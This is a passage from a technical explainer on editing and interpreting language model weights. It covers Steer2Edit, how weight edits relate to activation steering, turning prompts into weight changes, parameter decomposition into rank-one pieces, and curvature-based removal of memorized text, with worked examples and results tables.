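To choose λ, Sun and colleagues compute the cosine similarity g between v and the component's output for its average input. The strength is then

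λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components are left alone. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets 0. The method thus amplifies components that usually write along v, weakens those that usually write against it, and ignores the rest.

Sun and colleagues compared models edited with Steer2Edit to three activation steering methods at the same level of performance on unrelated tasks. Steer2Edit beat the best of the three by 9.8% on preferring true answers to plausible false ones, by 12.2% on shortening written reasoning, and by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests under attack. They also warn that people could use weight edits to weaken a model's safeguards.

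The edits for truthfulness and refusal fell mostly on a small number of attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that different kinds of component encode these behaviours, but it is better treated as a hypothesis to test by ablating the selected components, because the method selects components by how well their outputs align with v, and the researchers tuned separate editing limits for heads and neurons.

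*SALVE* also rescales existing weights, in image classifiers. A sparse autoencoder supplies a feature such as "church", and the edit multiplies each final-layer weight by

max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c measures how strongly the feature's direction involves the activation that the weight reads. This reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero in a ten-class test, with little effect on the other classes. When the model had classified a picture of a church and a golf ball as a church, the edit changed its answer to "golf ball". Steering activations along the same features, and an adapted version of ROME, suppressed classes about equally well. Three different edits thus had almost the same effect on this test, so the result cannot show which of them best reflects how the network recognises churches.

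### Where the equivalence ends

A bias acts at every position of every prompt, so no fixed bias can exactly reproduce contrastive activation addition, which adds its vector only at positions after the user's prompt. A simple weight edit also can't reproduce clamping an autoencoder feature, because the size of the change depends on the feature's activation, which is a nonlinear function of h.

On a small set of prompts, the two kinds of edit can still have the same effect. If the layer's input activations on those prompts are linearly independent, then for any chosen set of changes to the layer's outputs, there is a ΔW that produces them. Agreement on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence that the two edits will agree on others.

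Whether the edit comes before or after a nonlinear function also matters. In the maximum network, adding 1 to E after the ReLU changes the output on (3, 5) from 5 to 6 and on (8, 2) from 8 to 9. Giving E a bias of 1 inside the ReLU also changes the output on (3, 5) to 6, but on (8, 2) E stays at ReLU(2 − 600 + 1) = 0 and the output stays at 8.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, studied this for the gated MLPs in most recent language models, which compute

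MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ∘ (W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. They compared a small change Δh to the MLP's input with small changes to its three matrices, keeping only first-order terms. Steering contributes W_gΔh and W_uΔh in the same places where fine-tuning contributes ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. But fine-tuning also adds a term, ΔW_d m, that steering the input does not produce. Adila and colleagues conclude that it is better to steer the MLP's output, where an added vector can account for this term as well. Even without that term the match is only partial, since a single Δh would have to reproduce the changes from both W_g and W_u, and it has far fewer entries than the MLP has neurons.

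Steering the MLP's output still misses changes to attention. In a Llama model, MLP outputs were only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's full output. Adila and colleagues therefore edited the residual stream after each whole layer:

h′ = h + W₂W₁h

where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers and W₂ turns these back into a full vector. They trained both matrices on six question-answering, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. They also tried a single trained vector per layer, which is equivalent to a bias. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from fine-tuning all the weights, in percentage points.

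| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Trained edit after each layer | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The trained edit used 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and it always beat ReFT, the earlier family of trained activation edits. According to the paper's summary, the edit also consistently outperformed LoRA, but LoRA did better on Qwen.

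Two edits can have similar accuracy but compute different functions. Adila and colleagues show this with a simplified layer that adds F(x) to its input x. Let x be a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x).

| Model | Formula | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x + ReLU(x) | 2 | −1 |
| Weight edit | x + a·ReLU(x) | 1 + a | −1 |
| Activation edit after the layer | b(x + ReLU(x)) | 2b | −b |
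| Both | b(x + a·ReLU(x)) | b(1 + a) | −b |

Getting outputs of 2 and −3 requires b = 3 and a = −1/3. The weight edit alone can't change the output for the input −1, because x bypasses the weight. The activation edit alone can't produce this pair either, because it always keeps the outputs in a ratio of −2 to 1.

Training both kinds of edit together helped little at first, because they learned similar directions. Adila and colleagues then forced the two edits' outputs to be at right angles. With this constraint, Qwen reached 38.8% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 37.6% for LoRA alone and 37.3% for the activation edit alone. The small Llama model reached 31.1%, slightly worse than with either edit alone. The two kinds of edit can therefore express different functions, but combining them brought a small and inconsistent benefit in these tests.

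### Writing a prompt into the weights

A prompt changes a model's activations without changing its weights, but in *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin and colleagues proved that a weight edit can have the same effect on a transformer layer. Suppose that an instruction comes before a question. Let a be the vector that enters the MLP at one token of the question when the instruction is absent, and a + δ the vector when it is present. Without the instruction, the layer gives exactly the same output at that token if

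W′ = W + Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖² and b′ = b + δ

where W is the MLP's first matrix and b is its output bias. Multiplying W′ by a gives Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), so the rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as it would with the instruction. The residual connection carries a past the MLP, and the new bias supplies the missing δ. The proof works for any nonlinear function in the MLP. The change to W is the same as a ROME edit with a as the key, W(a + δ) as the new value and the identity matrix for C.

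Each token needs its own edit. Suppose W is the identity matrix, a token's activation is a = (1, 2), and the instruction shifts its output by δ = (2, −1). The edited matrix W′ has rows (1.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.6), so W′a = (3, 1), which equals a + δ. But W′ leaves another token's activation, (2, −1), unchanged. If the instruction would also have shifted that token's output by δ, the edit fails to reproduce the shift.

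Dherin and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model prompted with regression examples, the implied weight change exactly equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error over those examples. This does not show that large language models carry out gradient descent when they learn from a prompt.

Later work extends the proof to more realistic layers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one change to the MLP's first matrix and a change to the last layer's biases. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact result for layers like those in Gemma, where the edit changes both input matrices of the gated MLP and a vector of multipliers. This result requires every entry of the vector being multiplied to be nonzero, because a multiplier cannot change a zero.

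Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one fixed edit that approximates all the token-specific ones. For the bias, the least-squares answer is the average of δ over many tokens. This is a difference between average activations with and without the instruction, much like an ordinary steering vector. They see this as a justification for averaging contrasting activations, although it shows only that the average is the best constant, not that a constant is good enough. For the matrix, the answer is

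ΔW = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Mazzawi and colleagues applied such edits layer by layer to Gemma 3 1B and compared the edited model without the instruction to the original model with the instruction.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
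| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic edits needed only ten examples. In another test, the edited model's rewrites of toxic comments were as harmless as those the original model wrote when instructed, but they were less similar in meaning to the reference answers. The edits worked much worse for recalling capitals. For the invented pairs, accuracy dropped significantly when the questions used a different template, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The exact theorem gives every token its own edit, so it doesn't guarantee that a fixed edit will work on new prompts.

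### Similar curves as the strength increases

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning of a few weights, LoRA and activation steering into one formula:

h(next) = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias b. LoRA usually changes only W, by adding a product of two thin matrices, and local fine-tuning can change both W and b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength, so researchers can increase a weight edit gradually, as they would a steering vector.

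To measure the effects, Xu and colleagues gave each prompt two matching answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities p and n, then

preference = log(p / n)

utility = log((p + n) / (1 − p − n))

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours, and utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task. Suppose, for example, that p = 0.3 and n = 0.1, which gives a preference of 1.10 and a utility of −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.02, preference rises to 2.20, but utility falls to −1.39. A weakness of the utility score is that a fluent review counts as a failure if it differs from both prepared answers.

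They edited one layer in each of two models, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The three kinds of edit produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths, then the slope changed and the curve levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the edit became stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

Xu and colleagues explain this by the distance from natural activations. In their model, an edit moves activations along the direction for the concept, and the rest of the network becomes less able to use them as they leave the normal range. They describe this loss with a factor D(m), which is largest at the points where the edited activations come closest to natural ones:

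preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = β′D(m) + c′

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data. These formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. However, D(m) has three adjustable numbers for positive strengths and three more for negative ones, so it can fit many smooth curves. A good fit does not establish that leaving the natural range caused the decline.

Edits with similar curves can still differ in how well they work. Xu and colleagues evaluated the steered responses on ten concept sets from *AxBench*, using the benchmark's overall score. All the trained edits in this table used the standard fine-tuning objective.

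| Edit | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.471 |
| Difference in means, added as a vector | 1.055 | 0.995 |
| Trained vector | 1.449 | 1.580 |
| LoRA | 1.519 | 1.318 |
| Local fine-tuning | 1.454 | 1.129 |

A trained vector did about as well as the weight edits on Gemma and better on Qwen, even though it amounts to changing only a bias. The untrained vector scored much lower on both models, so training made a bigger difference than the choice between weights and activations. Each edit changed a single layer and targeted one attribute. Fine-tuning normally changes many layers, which could still give it an advantage on more complex behaviours.

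## Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed or rewired

Most weight edits change a matrix, an attention head or a neuron, because these are the parts the network's architecture defines. But training doesn't necessarily give each part a separate role. In parameter decomposition, researchers search the weights for pieces that do have separate roles, so that they can remove or rewire one piece at a time.

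### Why neurons, heads and layers may be the wrong units

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and several heads or layers can share one computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue, though that mechanism may involve neurons in several layers. Deleting one of those neurons would remove only part of the fact, and perhaps parts of other things too.

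They propose looking for mechanisms as directions in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight in the network. If a direction stores the fact about the sky, changing the weights along it should alter the output only when the network uses that fact.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a computation shared by attention heads in the second layer of a small language model. One head attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous token head, but several other heads do some of the same work. A single piece of the layer's query matrix, which spans all the heads, mattered for all of them. Ablating this piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query piece had little effect.

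Sparse autoencoders also use units other than neurons and heads, but they describe activations. Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, come closer to describing a computation. However, a transcoder's features are part of the transcoder, not the original MLP, so they don't show which of the original weights to change.

### Four requirements for a decomposition

Current methods write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

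W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Like a rank-one edit, each piece reads one direction, V, and writes another, U. For an activation h, it adds (V·h)U to the output. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

The first layer of the maximum network splits into three pieces:

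| Piece | What it reads | What it writes, before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | x − y | Adds it to A and subtracts it from B |
| Copy x | x | Adds it to C |
| Copy y | y | Adds it to D |

Every matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
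- On each input, researchers can remove the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The requirement about combinations means that on the input (3, 5), the network needs the comparison as well as "copy y". Removing both the comparison and "copy x" leaves D = 5 and an output of 5, but removing the comparison alone sets both switches to 0, which opens both paths and gives 8. As long as the comparison stays, B keeps F shut, and "copy x" can be removed by any amount without changing the output.

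Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example that reproduces the right output for that example. The network would then need only one component per input, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Switching on components that belong to other examples would reveal this problem by making the output wrong.

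Limiting each piece to rank one keeps it fairly simple, but one piece can still do two jobs. If two pieces write to the same direction U, their sum U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a small penalty that is larger for one piece needed on half of all inputs than for two pieces each needed on a quarter.

### From gradient estimates to adversarial ablations

Braun and colleagues published the first version of the method in January 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks. But each component was a complete set of weights, so 100 components needed 100 times as much memory as the network.

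In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, pointed out further problems. Researchers had to choose k in advance, the method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and gradients often give poor estimates of what an ablation would do. Their version uses rank-one pieces and tests them with actual ablations. A second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input, and each training step multiplies the piece by

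m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength between 0 and 1. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high values of g, so g should stay high only for pieces that the network needs. This version decomposed all the earlier toy networks and two harder ones that had defeated the gradient method.

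Random ablations can easily miss a serious mistake. Suppose the second network wrongly gives the comparison an importance of 0 on (3, 5), along with "copy x". The output is then

5 + ReLU(3c − 200m)

where c is the random strength of "copy x" and m that of the comparison. This differs from 5 only if m is below 0.015c, which happens in fewer than 1% of draws. The average error is just 0.0075, but the worst combination, c = 1 and m = 0, gives an error of 3.

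The 2026 method therefore also uses adversarial ablations, choosing r by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. This search can miss the worst case, so passing the test means only that the search found no damaging combination. In the example, the output doesn't respond to small changes in m unless m is already close to 0, so gradient ascent from a typical starting point would find nothing.

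Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused pieces may add small errors that normally cancel. If 50 pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1, removing only the second 50 raises the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts to stop it from exploiting such noise on single inputs. They don't yet know how much robustness a decomposition should have.

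### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each token position.

They then measured how well the model predicts text using the pieces without Δ. In the table, lower loss is better. For each loss, the last column shows what share of its training compute the unedited model had used when it reached the same loss.

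| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The losses are close together, but the last column shows that the decomposition misses much of what the model learned late in training. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces also ruins the output. In an adversarial search for such combinations, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

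The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But Bushnaq and colleagues had trained the decomposition to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both for the same goals, the advantage disappeared, although the decomposition performed better when the goal in testing differed from the one in training.

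The two methods differed more clearly when researchers allowed more parts. Transcoders used nearly all the extra parts, often by splitting one broad feature into several narrow ones. The weight decomposition still used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts as the number available grew eightfold. This is some evidence that its parts reflect structure in the network and not just the size of the decomposition.

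### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used three tests to search for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction.

| Test during the search | Pieces found | P("her") with all other pieces removed | P("her") with adversarial ablation of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the others together | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
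| Weaken the others at random | 14 | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two pathways. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to female names and words about women. Attention in the last layer copies this information to the position of "lost". Ablating the last piece of this pathway in the full model changed the top prediction to "his". The other pathway, in the third layer's MLP, detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

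These six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, because removing everything else also removes the competing predictions. The adversary can bring back pieces that favour other words without the pieces that normally counteract them. The six pieces are therefore enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, since researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. The figure of 150 could also be too high if the adversary exploited noise, or too low because each attack during the search had only four steps.

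The corresponding search for "The prince lost" found 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the circuit for "princess". The search also produced a six-piece version, whose pathway for gender responds to both male and female contexts. When the model processed the "princess" prompt using only those six pieces, it predicted "his". The model may therefore use male pronouns by default, with the information from "princess" overriding that default.

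### Rewriting emoticons by hand

Each piece has separate reading and writing directions, so a researcher can change what it does without changing when it acts. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and "XD". They wanted the model to continue every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face, without changing how it handles colons and other symbols in ordinary text.

They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but barely respond to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its writing direction:

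W′ = W + (U′ − U)Vᵀ, with U′ = −αu/‖u‖

where u is the direction for "o" in the unembedding matrix and α is the strength. The minus sign is there because V·h is negative at the start of an emoticon, so the two signs cancel and the logit for "o" rises.

The edit worked, but fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples achieved a better balance between predicting "o" and limiting side effects on other text. With only ten examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on nearby tokens but larger ones on text in general. The comparison depended partly on the decomposition, which supplied the training examples by showing where the chosen piece was active. Bushnaq and colleagues measured success only at those positions, so the results don't show how many emoticons the edit missed.

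They call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after noticing a few pieces that seemed to deal with nothing else. The example shows that a piece's reading direction can be specific enough to support an edit, but it doesn't show that most behaviours have such a piece.

### Deleting and swapping "np" and "pd"

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. The rest of the weights stay in Δ. Training leaves Δ intact on ordinary text but ablates it adversarially on the chosen inputs, so the pieces have to reproduce the model's output there without it.

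The ordinary text keeps training from producing pieces that also respond to unrelated inputs. Suppose the chosen inputs only produce activations along (1, 0). A piece that reads (1, 0) and a piece that reads (1, 5) then behave identically on those inputs, but only the second also responds to (0, 1). Without ordinary text, training does not favor the first, and removing the second would disturb unrelated inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text and Δ, ablating any piece they found had large side effects on other text.

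They tested the method on a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using two common lines of Python code. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The decomposition produced 248 pieces, some specific to one line and others used by both. Ablating the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion and changed the model's predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

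They then tried to swap the completions. For this they took two pairs of pieces from the tenth layer, one pair in the matrix that produces the attention values and one in the MLP's output matrix. In each pair, one piece was specific to "numpy" and the other to "pandas". If a₁ and a₂ are the usual values of V₁·h and V₂·h on their own prompts, exchanging the outputs amounts to

W′ = W − U₁V₁ᵀ − U₂V₂ᵀ + (a₂/a₁)U₂V₁ᵀ + (a₁/a₂)U₁V₂ᵀ

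The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. The KL divergence was below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. These side effects may be larger than those of the deletion. If two answers start out equally likely, a KL divergence of 0.01 means their probabilities shift to about 57% and 43%, and 0.1 means a shift to about 71% and 29%.

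A swap is a stricter test of the explanation than a deletion, because breaking any necessary step can make "np" disappear, whether that step recognises "numpy", moves information between tokens or writes the answer. For the swap to work, V must respond to the right package name and U must carry information that later layers turn into the right abbreviation. General damage would be very unlikely to produce "pd" after "numpy" and "np" after "pandas". The swap also tests something that training did not directly optimise, because the decomposition is trained with ablations but never with exchanged outputs.

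The maximum network shows the same difference. On (3, 5), removing "copy y" changes the output from 5 to 0, which shows only that the network needs this piece. If the pieces copy x and y, swapping their outputs should set C = y and D = x and make the network return the smaller number. It does so on every allowed input. For example, (3, 5) gives 3 and (8, 2) gives 2.

Even so, a successful swap doesn't prove that the model stores the association only in that pair. The new output could override what other layers supply, as a ROME edit may do, but this is less of a concern here because the swap uses directions already in the model at roughly their normal strength. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they left out no failed attempts. They acknowledge that short memorized phrases are easy targets and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

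They also used the method to extract the 1,638 pieces that the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Running the model on these pieces alone gave a KL divergence of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English text, the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

### Removing directions that few inputs share

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) also splits matrices into rank-one pieces, but orders them by the curvature of the loss. A direction in the weights has high curvature if moving either way along it makes the loss rise steeply.

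Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example and 0 for 999 others averages only 0.1, while a direction shared by all 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, averages 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized text and spare general abilities.

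For each matrix W, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, and average aaᵀ and ggᵀ over many tokens.
2. Compute the eigenvectors vⱼ of the first average, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of the second, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. Write W as the sum of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)uᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, and estimate each piece's curvature as λᵢμⱼ.
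4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. They add up to 20, so keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first piece.

Merullo and colleagues used this 60% setting on two MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of memorized training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of historical quotations. For comparison, they deleted the smallest singular values of selected matrices and tried BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove.

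| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature pieces removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Removing low-curvature pieces worked much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which neither edit had targeted. But removing small singular values worked about as well, so these results don't show that curvature is the crucial property. Better evidence comes from an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. It could only learn those labels by memorizing them. Both edits reduced how often it gave the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It then gave the correct label for 66.5% of these images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after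 the singular-value edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit, but only to 67.8% with the singular-value edit.

The edited language model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
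| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, so it did not cleanly separate memory from reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, since both would have low average curvature. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little.

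Building the edit requires no examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues used such examples to choose which layers to edit. They expect that further training could bring some of the memories back, and they don't claim that the memories are gone.

### Redundancy, random seeds and cost

Parameter decomposition handles redundant mechanisms poorly. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and marking the other as unneeded. Even adversarial ablation won't reveal the mistake, because it never removes the kept mechanism. But if a researcher deletes the kept mechanism to erase the answer, the other can still produce it, much as backup heads take over when name movers are ablated.

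Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden duplicates by ablating each piece twice, once in the full model and once in a model reduced to the needed pieces. If ablating a piece does harm only in the reduced model, something in the full model is probably compensating for its loss. In a toy network they trained to copy a number in two redundant ways, the decomposition missed many of the duplicates. They found no sign of hidden duplicates for "np" and "pd", but some for CSS. The test works for only a small fraction of pieces, so they regard the question as open.

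Repeating a decomposition from a different random start gives different pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-layer model twice, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions. The targeted decompositions for "np" and "pd" agreed more closely, especially in their reading directions. Some disagreement is harmless, because some matrices can be split in several equally good ways and only the sum of the pieces is meaningful. The two-dimensional identity matrix, for instance, can be split into one piece along each of any two perpendicular directions. The similarity scores don't distinguish harmless disagreement from real errors.

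The pieces also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. The targeted decomposition of the four-layer model found 77 pieces for the two Python lines, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs. One reason is that two pieces can merge if they are always active together on the chosen inputs. An editor who wants to change only one of them would need inputs where one is active without the other.

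Full decomposition takes a lot of compute even for a small model. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that the network that predicts importance has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The targeted decomposition for CSS needed about 7% of the compute of the full one. But the largest model in any of these decomposition experiments is about the size of GPT-2 small, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that larger models may bring problems not yet seen.
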